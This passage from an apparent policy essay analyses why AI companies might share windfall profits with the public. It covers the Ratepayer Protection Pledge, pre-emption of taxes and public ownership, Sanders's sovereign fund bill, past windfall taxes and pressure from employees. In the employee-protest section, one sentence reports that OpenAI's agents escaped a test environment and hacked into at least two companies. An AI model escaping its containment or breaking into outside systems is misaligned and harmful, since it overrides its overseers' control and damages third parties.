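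The evidence from market crashes is mixed. *Social Capital, Trust, and Firm Performance* (Lins, Servaes and Tamayo, 2017) found that companies with high social-responsibility ratings had returns 4 to 7 percentage points higher than those with low ratings during the 2008–2009 financial crisis. *Does CSR Matter in Times of Crisis?* (Bae and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same effect among 1,750 American companies in the pandemic crash of 2020 and found none. All these studies of goodwill rated companies on what they had already done, so a windfall signatory, which has only made a promise, should expect less protection.

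### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

In 2026, AI companies made a promise about electricity bills under this kind of public pressure. Data centres need new power plants and power lines, and utilities usually spread the cost of building them across all their customers, including households. Klaus and MacCarthy cite a projection by the consultancy ICF that household rates will rise by 15% to 40% by 2030 unless the rules change. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity. Data centres accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from a recent auction, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s data centre power pledge draws scepticism from energy experts*.

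President Trump promised in his State of the Union address that technology companies would provide for their own power needs. The following week, on 4 March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. "They need some P.R. help," Trump said of the data centres, as quoted in Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs*.

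The table sets out the five commitments in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), and what each leaves open.

| What the companies promise | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|
| Build, bring or buy the new power they need, and pay its full cost | They add spare capacity for the public only "where possible" |
| Pay for the grid upgrades their data centres require | How to decide which upgrades those are |
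| Pay for power brought online for them, even if they don't use it | The rates, which they will "voluntarily negotiate" |
| Hire and train local people | How many |
| Help to keep the grid reliable, and share backup generators in a shortage | They share generators only "whenever possible" |

The third commitment matters because a utility may build a power plant for a data centre that closes early or never opens, leaving other customers to pay for the plant.

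These commitments have no legal force. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) says that the companies "guarantee" household electricity costs will not rise because of data centres. It declares the pledge national policy but creates no penalty for breaking it, and companies can leave at any time. They also can't keep the promise entirely on their own, because state commissions set household rates. The utility FirstEnergy has argued that existing grid rules can prevent a company from paying for its own upgrades even if it wants to.

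On 23 July, Trump announced that 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, had since joined the pledge (Boak and Daly, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*, 2026). The governors promised to carry out its principles only "to the greatest extent possible". Most Republican governors signed, while Democratic governors said the White House hadn't contacted them (Guillén, *Trump expands data center power price pledge*, 2026). The White House now counts more than 300 organisations on its *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* page. It responds to doubts about enforcement by saying that everyone who sets, pays or charges power prices has made a commitment, but the additional signatures don't give households a way to enforce those commitments.

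Several officials have tried to make the pledge firmer. On the day Duke Energy joined, North Carolina's governor and attorney general asked it to make its promise enforceable (McLaughlin, 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally binding*). In August, PJM proposed cutting power to large new data centres during shortages if they hadn't brought their own supply. Its plan would allow compensation for the cuts, but PJM pointed out that the pledge obliges data centres to waive it (Chilsen, 2026, *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*). A promise with no legal force can therefore still be useful to a regulator that has power over the company.

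Congress has been more cautious. In July, a House committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act by 52 votes to 0 (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, 2026). The bill would require state commissions to consider charging data centres the full cost of their new power and grid upgrades, but the commissions could still say no, according to PYMNTS. Google and Microsoft supported the bill. The full House passed it on 16 September, but analysts doubted that the Senate would follow before the November elections (Howland, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, 2026).

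### A signature or strong terms

States have set the firmest terms. In November 2025, four months before the pledge, Virginia's regulator created a separate class for customers that need at least 25 megawatts. As Klaus and MacCarthy explain, these customers must sign contracts for at least 14 years and put up collateral. They must pay at least 60% of the generation costs they contract for, and 85% of transmission and distribution costs, even if they don't use the power.

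If a data centre contracts for $100 million of generation a year and closes after four years, under Virginia's rule it still owes at least $600 million over the remaining ten. Under the pledge it should pay the full $1 billion, but a utility can collect the full amount only if the company has also signed a contract to pay it.

Even a contract may not settle who pays. In April, the utility AES Indiana (2026) filed an agreement under a state law and said Google would pay for all of its own energy and any new infrastructure its data centre needs. The Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer group, objected in *IURC Must Prioritize Public Interest in AES Indiana Data Center Proposal* and called on the state to change the deal so that Google pays its "full and fair share".

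Public pressure thus got companies to sign the pledge quickly, but it produced strong terms mainly where a regulator could impose them. The Next Web reports that, according to consumer groups, some signatories have fought state rules that would hold them to the pledge. Baron and Diermeier's model would predict this behavior from companies that want the praise at the lowest cost.

The companies don't seem to have received much praise for the pledge. Boak and Daly write that its first version did little to comfort voters, and The Next Web cites a Consumer Reports survey in which 75% of adults lacked confidence that large developers would cover all their costs. Klaus and MacCarthy support the pledge but doubt that it will turn opponents of data centres into supporters, because few of them object mainly to the cost of electricity.

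A windfall promise would probably face less pressure for strong terms than a promise about electricity bills, because voters see their electricity bill every month, while a windfall may never arrive and no state commission is responsible for collecting it.

### A SpaceX share for every child

On 19 October 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that next year he would give "one of my SpaceX shares to every kid in America", and that this would be "the first of many". SpaceX owns xAI, so its shares are partly a stake in AI. Berkowitz calculates in *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America* (2026) that, at $146.03 each, shares for the country's roughly 72 million under-18s would be worth about $10.5 billion. That is roughly 0.5% of the company and, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk vows to give a share of SpaceX stock* (2026), about 1.2% of Musk's wealth.

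Musk promised SpaceX shares to every US child one day after Anthropic announced its fund. In response to that news, he first recommended that Anthropic give shares directly to the public, then said he would do so himself. Rao (2026), in *Musk pledges SpaceX share giveaway to every US child*, places the offer among technology companies' efforts to win over an increasingly sceptical public. Competition for public favour can evidently produce promises very quickly, and this one is close to the direct benefit that most people in the JUST Capital poll wanted.

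It is a personal gift, not a commitment by the company to share windfall profits, and it does not depend on the company making extraordinary profits. But a child who keeps the share will gain if SpaceX's share price rises. If the price rose tenfold, each share would be worth about $1,460.

Musk didn't say whether "kid" means everyone under 18, whether children who aren't citizens will qualify, or how he will deliver the shares. Still, he named an amount and a year, so the public will know by the end of 2027 whether the shares have arrived.

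## The threat of taxes and public ownership

A company may give away part of a windfall because it expects that a government would otherwise take more. By giving first, it can choose the amount, the form and often the recipients, and it may leave voters with too little reason to press for a law.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled this for pollution. In their model, firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to campaign for regulation, which takes time and money. If they do, they and the firms compete for influence over the rules. Firms can avoid that contest by cleaning up enough beforehand that consumers no longer find a campaign worthwhile.

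Suppose a strict pollution standard would be worth $25 million to the people who live near a factory, and a campaign certain to win it would cost them $10 million. They would campaign, because they would gain $15 million. But if the factory has already made pollution cuts worth slightly more than $15 million to them, the standard would add less than $10 million, so they don't campaign. The factory gains as long as the voluntary cuts cost it less than the standard and the fight against it would have. The residents do about as well as they would have by campaigning.

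Companies usually keep a competitor out of a market by making entry less rewarding, for example by building more capacity than they need. Sharing windfall profits would instead make consumers better off, so they would have less reason to push for taxes or public ownership.

The paper tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat. Firms cut their releases as membership grew. This fits the model, but members of these groups may also be customers, employees and neighbours. Firms may have been responding to pressure from them in those roles rather than to the prospect of a law.

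A windfall-sharing commitment has two disadvantages compared with cleaner air. Residents already have the cleaner air when they decide whether to campaign, while voters get nothing from a promise until it is triggered, and they may doubt that the company will pay even then. The sums at stake are also much larger relative to the cost of a campaign. If campaigners could win half of a company worth $1 trillion, a gift of 5% would still leave $450 billion to win, so committed campaigners would have little reason to stop. The gift would work mainly on people who supported the campaign only mildly, and the gap between the two Verasight polls suggests that there may be many of them.

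### What a 5% gift has to achieve

Giving away 5% of a company worth $1 trillion costs shareholders $50 billion, and a law that took half the company would cost them $500 billion. If the gift's only benefit is to make that law less likely, it pays off only when it cuts the chance of the law by more than ten percentage points (50/500).

If the law would count the gift towards the public's half, the company needs a slightly smaller reduction in the chance. Starting from 20%, it would need to reduce the chance to about 11%. Under either rule, a company that initially puts the chance below 10% cannot justify the gift in this way, even if the gift would remove the threat completely.

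A milder threat justifies a smaller gift. If the government wanted 10% of the company, a 5% gift would have to make that outcome 50 percentage points less likely to be worthwhile. Executives who offer 5% must therefore think a very harsh law is fairly likely, or expect some other benefit from the gift.

### Why each company wants the others to give

A lower threat benefits every company in the industry, including those that gave nothing. Suppose four companies are each worth $1 trillion, and each 5% gift makes the 50% law four percentage points less likely. That reduction is worth $20 billion to each of the four. The table shows what each company gains or loses.

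| Companies that give | Fall in the chance of the law | Each giver | Each company that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 points | loses $30 billion | gains $20 billion |
| Three | 12 points | gains $10 billion | gains $60 billion |
| All four | 16 points | gains $30 billion | none refuse |

All four companies do better if everyone gives than if nobody does, but each gains more by refusing than by giving, whatever the others choose. When three have given, the fourth gains $60 billion by staying out and $30 billion by joining. This is the free-rider problem, and without some way to bind them all, probably none will give.

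A company that wants to remove the threat has good reason to propose that it and all its rivals give the same percentage at the same time. Giving would then not make it less attractive to investors than its rivals, and taking the proposal to the government may also reduce the antitrust risk.

### The proposals of 2026

Sam Altman of OpenAI was discussing a public stake long before Congress had a bill to create one. He first raised the idea of government equity with the Trump administration in early 2025, according to CNBC reporting cited in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*. That February, Trump signed an executive order calling for a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, but did not cite AI as a reason.

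On 6 April 2026, OpenAI published a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. It proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI developers and in companies that adopt their technology, and could pay the returns directly to citizens, whatever their wealth. The paper also proposed taxes on robots, a four-day week and safety nets that would start automatically, as The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes. OpenAI committed to very little. On its page introducing the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), it called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offered research grants of up to $100,000.

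Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much more drastic measure to the Senate on 1 June, a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Payment in stock matters because a company can be worth $1 trillion while its annual profits are small, so a tax on profits might collect little for years.

Altman asked to see Sanders that same week, and they talked for nearly an hour. Altman said he also wanted the public to own equity in AI companies but could not support 50% (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*). Sanders wanted half so that the public would have the power to make decisions, and he also objected to the AI industry's election spending. His spokesperson said Altman had not committed to any of the senator's main points.

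Trump joined in on Friday, 5 June, telling reporters on Air Force One that he was considering "a partnership with the American public" and that AI executives would probably visit the White House the following week. The idea surprised the chief executives, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) cites a report by the news site NOTUS that the administration had talked to several companies about giving up shares voluntarily. The shares would pay for public priorities, possibly including dividends to citizens.

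Five days later Trump spoke of "giving back something to the public" and added, "I think it'll make it very popular." The executives had reportedly not yet received their invitations (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans 'Very Rich'*). His cabinet disagreed about what to do with the shares. Fortune, citing Semafor, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares towards Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children.

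Anthropic's economic framework, published on 10 June, recommended government help for three levels of national unemployment: 5%, 10% and an "unprecedented" level that the company did not quantify. The rate was then 4.3%. For the worst case, Anthropic listed a basic income, sovereign wealth funds and ways to share equity. In an accompanying essay, Dario Amodei suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. These larger measures depended on lawmakers. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company also committed $200 million to research on economic policy and $150 million to a fellowship programme. Together these commitments came to less than 0.04% of the company's value at the time, which was more than $900 billion.

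Sanders introduced his bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, on 18 June. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, including receipts from data centres, advanced robotics and the sale of large models. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, and the two could not share directors or lend to each other. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that a company that failed to hand over its stock would still owe it, plus a penalty of only $1 million.

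Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. The senator's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. A 5% annual dividend would come to $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American.

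On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested a 5% stake for the public. According to *OpenAI’s Bizarre Master Plan* by exploringchatgpt, each leading American developer would put 5% of its equity into a public fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so its 5% would be worth $42.6 billion.

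Altman's reported plan fits the free-rider argument closely, since OpenAI would not have to give alone. The newspaper's sources also said the donation was meant to maintain good relations with the administration and limit political damage, according to a Ukrainian summary by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США*. The talks were preliminary, and formal action would probably need Congress's approval.

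### Where the proposals stood in December

None of the federal proposals appears to have produced a public stake by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main terms | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's April paper | A public fund that invests in AI and can pay citizens | Policy ideas only |
| Sanders's bill | Half the stock of large AI companies, with votes | Introduced but not law |
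| Trump's partnership | Companies give up shares voluntarily | No public agreement on size or terms |
| Anthropic's June framework | Public support that rises with unemployment | Recommendations to government |
| Altman's reported plan | 5% from each leading developer | No public agreement |

Sanders's bill had no official cosponsors in June. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first, though he could reintroduce it in the next Congress. The accord that six companies signed with Trump in September dealt with safety checks rather than shares.

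*Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund in October. Altman had reportedly suggested the same percentage for every company, but Anthropic did not wait for its rivals. Fear of a 50% stake cannot easily explain that decision, since a company that gives alone bears the whole cost while its rivals share the benefit.

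On 25 November, Elon Musk doubled his October offer of one SpaceX share for each American child. SpaceX itself would give the second share, so both the company and its founder have now made a promise. Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*, puts the total at about $18.35 billion and notes that Musk gave no date for the new distribution. Musk wrote of "every child in America", but Sinkewicz (2026), in *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*, describes a gift to every active Trump Account, which will cost less if many children don't have one. Whatever Musk's reasons, the plan resembles the use of AI equity that Bessent reportedly preferred in June.

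### Windfall taxes that governments have passed

Executives will pay to avoid a law only if they think a government might pass it. Past windfall taxes suggest that governments can act quickly once large profits are visible, though they have generally taken much less than half of a company.

The United States taxed oil windfalls in 1980. President Carter was lifting price controls on American oil just as world prices soared, and Congress did not want producers to keep all the gain. Despite its name, the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax was a tax on each barrel rather than on profits. Producers paid up to 70% of the difference between the selling price and a base price that rose with inflation. On a barrel with a base price of $15 that sold for $35, a producer paying the top rate owed $14.

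The Congressional Research Service later found that the tax had raised about $80 billion, compared with the $393 billion in gross revenue that officials had projected. Companies could deduct the tax from their taxable income, so the government's net gain was only about $38 billion. Oil prices had fallen instead of continuing to rise, and Congress repealed the tax in 1988.

European governments responded similarly when energy prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That October, the European Union agreed on a "solidarity contribution" of at least 33% on the profits of oil, gas, coal and refining companies that were more than 20% above their recent average. A company that normally earned €10 billion and now earned €20 billion would owe at least 33% of the €8 billion above the threshold, or about €2.6 billion. The European Commission expected the measure to raise around €25 billion.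 ExxonMobil challenged it in court before the end of the year.

Britain's Conservative government resisted a windfall tax for months before announcing one in May 2022. The tax charged North Sea oil and gas producers an extra 25%, and the government expected to collect about £5 billion in the first year. Receipts for the 2022–23 fiscal year came to about £2.6 billion, even though the government raised the rate to 35% in January 2023. Producers could reduce their tax by investing more, at first saving about 91p for each extra pound they invested. Spain's 1.2% levy on large energy companies' sales raised about €1.6 billion in 2023. The oil company Repsol warned that it might invest elsewhere, and the levy expired at the end of 2024.

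Companies had no such escape from the tax that Britain's Labour government imposed on privatised utilities in 1997. It was a single payment based on the profits they had made in their first years after privatisation and the low prices at which the state had sold them. They could not change either figure afterwards, and the tax raised £5.2 billion. Sanders's tax on stock would also be a single payment, but AI companies have had plenty of warning. They could challenge it in court, perhaps as an unconstitutional taking of property, and might move their more valuable parts abroad before it took effect.

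An AI company that studied this record might think a tax on its profits more likely than the loss of half its stock. Suppose it sees a 30% chance of a windfall tax that would cost its shareholders $60 billion in today's money. The expected cost is $18 billion, so giving away $50 billion to avoid the tax would make no sense. A gift of 1%, worth $10 billion, would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the tax by about 17 percentage points.

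The company might do better still by promising to pay only if its profits become extraordinary, since the government would probably impose a windfall tax at that point anyway. But voters who doubt the promise would rather have shares now.

### Pressure without a new law

The Trump administration has obtained shares and revenue from companies without a new tax. It converted part of Intel's funding under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises chip factories, into a 9.9% stake in the company. AMD and Nvidia agreed to give the government part of their revenue from chip sales in China in return for export licences. Governments have power over a company whenever it needs a grant, permit or contract from them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had similar power over OpenAI because they could have tried to block its restructuring.

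AI developers need the federal government's goodwill to offer their main products. Less than a week before news of Altman's 5% plan broke, OpenAI had delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Anthropic had recently restored worldwide access to two of its models after restrictions linked to American export controls, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

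If a delay cost a company $5 billion, and better relations with the White House would prevent two such delays a year for five years, those relations would be worth up to $50 billion. That equals the cost of the 5% gift in the earlier example, so the gift could pay for itself even if it did not change the chance of the government taking a 50% stake. These numbers are only illustrative, but for this reason a company might offer shares to an administration that had not threatened to seize them.

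Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) want Congress to remove this kind of pressure. In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, they argue that Congress should reject federal stakes in AI companies and make clear that agencies may not use regulation, government contracts or export controls to favour particular firms.

### What a voluntary stake would buy

Altman argues that a financial stake is the best way to let the public share in the gains from AI. On this view, a 5% stake is a fair settlement because the public gets something valuable without years of litigation, and shareholders keep most of what they financed. The pre-emption model partly supports this view, because voters who give up a campaign after receiving the gift presumably think they have done at least as well as they would have by continuing it.

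The comparison with Alaska is weakened, however, by the fact that Alaska's fund, like Norway's, holds money from resources the government already owned or controlled, as the Cato Institute's Tad DeHaven points out in comments that Leddy reports. Sanders answers that AI also rests on a shared resource, the "collective knowledge of humanity". His argument seems to justify more than 5%, but if it fails, it is unclear why the companies owe the public any stock.

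The settlement would also leave out much of what Sanders wants. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* separates his case into an argument about money and one about democratic control, which the public would exercise through voting shares and equal representation on each company's board. A 5% holding gives the public almost no control and much less money. If the companies covered by Sanders's bill gave 5% instead of half, his fund would shrink from $7 trillion to $700 billion and the yearly dividend from just over $1,000 to about $100 a person.

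Critics could therefore see a small stake as a way to avoid stronger law. In the pre-emption model, a strong threat forces companies to give a lot. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) considers a case where the government turns to a voluntary agreement because political opposition has made a tax impossible. The agreement is then a weak substitute, and firms receive help and good publicity for modest efforts. The 2026 proposals look more like this second case, because a bill with no cosponsors was a weak threat and Trump seemed at least as interested in the popularity of "giving back" as in any particular amount.

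The government has a commitment problem too, because one Congress cannot stop the next from changing the law. A later Congress could keep the 5% of shares that a company has already given and still raise the company's taxes.

Opponents of public ownership worry less about the price than about giving the government a reason to protect the companies. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that Sanders's plan would give the government an incentive to make sure the companies never fail. DeHaven stresses that the government already regulates the companies and "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them." Fortune reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, fears that a government with direct control over AI could use it for surveillance and to enforce approved opinions.

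A government's conflict of interest grows with its stake in the company. Suppose a safety rule would lower the value of a $1 trillion company by 10%. A government with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion by imposing the rule, and one with a 50% stake would lose $50 billion. Sanders's commission would at least have the votes to make the company accept the rule. A small, passive stake would give the government a reason to regulate the company less strictly, but no extra power over it.

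Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it would not lose money on the purchase. But if AI stocks lost half their value, a $1,000 dividend would probably fall to about $500, and millions of voters would notice. Politicians might then face pressure to restore the payments by rescuing the companies.

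## Employees who want their company to share with the public

An AI company depends on a small number of researchers and engineers whom it can't quickly replace. They know which training methods have failed and what the company plans to try next, and much of this isn't written down. Rivals are eager to hire them. In June 2025, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. California, where several leading developers are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher who falls out with management can join a rival within weeks.

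Losing employees who want their company to share with the public can be extremely expensive. A group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

Baron and Diermeier's model of activist campaigns, in which a company gives in if refusing would cost it more, also applies to employees. Suppose 50 researchers threaten to resign unless their company signs the $3 billion windfall promise from the earlier example, and each departure would cost $100 million in delays. Losing all 50 would cost the company $5 billion, so it should sign if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that they will all leave. A petition alone is unlikely to convince executives that they will, because signing one is so easy.

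### How staff can apply pressure

Turning down a job offer is the easiest form of pressure for anyone with several offers, but the company may never learn the reason. A resignation is more visible, particularly if the person explains it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the company had come to put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic later that month.

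Former staff can also testify. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods hundreds of engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. Such inside knowledge would also help enforce a windfall-sharing commitment, since finance employees might be the first to notice if a signatory were shifting profits to stay below the trigger.

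Companies can make it expensive to speak out. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused anyway. OpenAI dropped the policy after journalists exposed it.

Employees who own shares can also put proposals to a shareholder vote. In 2019, Amazon staff used one to ask for a company-wide climate plan, and more than 8,000 employees signed a letter supporting it. The proposal won only about 30% of the vote, but that September, a day before a planned staff walkout, Amazon promised to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040. Staff would find it harder to win a vote at Anthropic. According to the company's *Form S-1* (2026), a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and employees' Class E stock carries votes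 only on limited matters.

### Whether a social promise makes hiring cheaper

A company might sign a windfall promise without any threat from staff if the promise helped it hire. Two sets of experiments tested whether a social commitment helps with hiring. The people they recruited didn't know they were taking part in research.

For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) first posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. She randomly assigned 434 American workers to read about the company's charitable giving or to read nothing about it. Some messages mentioned that the company had donated 1% of its profit. She then asked each worker for the lowest pay they would accept, up to 30 cents, for a one-minute task. A randomly chosen wage determined who got the work, so workers could not gain by asking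 for more than their true minimum.

Workers who read about the giving asked for 14.0 cents on average, and the others asked for 15.8 cents. The 11% difference was only marginally significant, but workers with perfect approval ratings responded much more strongly. They normally wanted about 7 cents more than everyone else, and reading the message cut that premium by about 6 cents.

For her second experiment, Burbano worked with a real start-up that was hiring for data entry on Elance, a marketplace for freelancers. Some of the 79 applicants read that the company wanted to have a positive effect on the community and the environment. Their bids averaged $73, 44% less than the $131 average for the rest. A few very high bids account for part of this gap. Without the most extreme ones, the estimated reduction was about $30. The message also mentioned excellent service to customers, which may have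 made the company sound like a better client.

The bids fell even though the start-up had only stated a goal and hadn't promised to donate anything. An AI company might therefore get much of the recruitment benefit from a vague promise, which would give it little reason to sign a binding one. But researchers who can read a contract and ask friends inside the company may be harder to impress than freelancers bidding for a few days' work.

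For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a data-entry company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people asked for details. The reply offered either $11 or $15 an hour, and half the versions included four sentences explaining that the company served charitable clients at cost. Those sentences raised applications by about 24%. Offering $15 instead of $11, a 36% increase, raised them by about 32%, so the message had about three-quarters of the effect of the higher wage.

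It also attracted better workers. Recruits who had read it spent about 15% less time on each piece of work and were about 4% more accurate. Hedblom and colleagues estimated that their output cost roughly 25% less per unit, and that a company spending $1 million a year on social responsibility would recover the money through better recruits if it employed more than 411 of them. That comes to about $2,400 a worker. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. At the same rate, a company of that size could justify spending about $13 million a year. This estimate is based on data-entry workers, and a better AI researcher is worth far more to a company.

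A company's support for good causes can also make staff behave worse. List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 3,000 people for short online jobs and found that about a fifth more of them shirked when the employer advertised its charitable giving. They attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to do something bad. Hedblom's team found the opposite. Its workers worked faster and took shorter breaks on days when they saw on screen that the client was a charity, and their accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point. The effect on behaviour after hiring is therefore uncertain, but there is stronger evidence that a social message attracts applicants.

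If these results carried over to AI companies, the savings could be large. A company that spends $5 billion a year on pay would save $550 million if its staff accepted 11% less, slightly more than the $500 million in yearly benefits assumed earlier. But the workers in these experiments didn't bear any of the cost of their employer's generosity, and AI researchers would, because they receive much of their pay in shares. In the earlier example, a pledge of 20% of a likely windfall lowered the share price by 12%. A researcher offered $10 million in shares would then receive $8.8 million. That is a slightly bigger pay cut than the workers on Mechanical Turk accepted, and the company could hardly expect the researcher to take a second one. If the company signed early, when the promise lowered the share price by only 0.6%, the researcher would lose $60,000 and most of the saving would remain.

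### What staff have demanded so far

AI company employees have organised several large protests since 2018, mostly about military work, safety and control of the company.

In 2018, Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees, less than 5% of Google's staff, signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The employees won partly because the contract was worth little to Google at the time, reportedly at least $9 million, although managers hoped it would lead to much more. In February 2025, Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles.

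OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back. Microsoft had told them it had jobs for everyone. The board might have survived a protest, but mass resignations would have left it with almost no company. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal.

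Former OpenAI employees had less power because they had already left. They opposed the company's plan, announced in December 2024, to free its business from the control of the nonprofit that had founded it. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a federal court to let them submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They said that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit staff. Later that month, about ten former employees, along with academics and other critics, signed *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general's objections probably influenced that decision more than the letter did, because they could have gone to court. But the former employees helped explain to them what was at stake.

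Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed the open letter *We Will Not Be Divided* in 2026, after the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. They asked their companies to resist the same pressure. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

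On 28 July 2026, employees from across the industry published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). It asks for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

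| Protest | Main demand | Signers | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | End Project Maven and rule out military technology | About 4,000 | Google let the contract lapse, but dropped its promise on weapons in 2025 |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | More than 700 of about 770 | Altman returned within days |
| Former OpenAI staff, 2025 | Keep the nonprofit in control | 12 in the court brief, about 10 in the open letter | The nonprofit kept control |
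| Google and OpenAI, 2026 | Resist the Pentagon's terms | Nearly 1,000 | Both companies reportedly kept negotiating |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Government help to build tools for a slowdown | 1,134, later 1,324 | Four company leaders backed a joint slowdown in September |

It is hard to say how much the last letter achieved, because its signers included senior executives, Dario Amodei among them, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Altman also had a separate reason to reconsider. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies. He later said that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic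 Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's October filing for its share sale as indicating that the company won't slow down alone.

None of these five campaigns asked a company to promise the public a share of profits that it would otherwise keep. The former OpenAI employees came closest. *Not For Private Gain* objected, among other things, to removing the cap on investors' returns. Any profits above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit. OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control, as the letter's signers wanted, but removed the cap.

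### Employees pay for a gift of shares

Employees who own shares lose money when their company gives shares away. An engineer with $10 million of stock loses $500,000 if the company gives 5% of itself to the public. Giving up a drone contract, by comparison, costs each employee almost nothing.

When OpenAI employees demanded Altman's return in 2023, they had a financial reason to want it. Investors were about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale was at risk if he stayed away. Many of the employees surely wanted him back for other reasons too. But their protest is poor evidence that more than 90% of a company's staff would threaten to leave over a demand that would make them poorer.

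For employees who do care about the public, a company-wide gift delivers far more for each dollar they give up than a personal donation would. The 5% gift costs the engineer $500,000, but the public receives $50 billion, or $100,000 for every dollar the engineer loses. A personal donation of the same size would give the public only $500,000. An employee who would never donate that much alone might therefore still support a gift by the whole company, provided the other shareholders could be made to join in.

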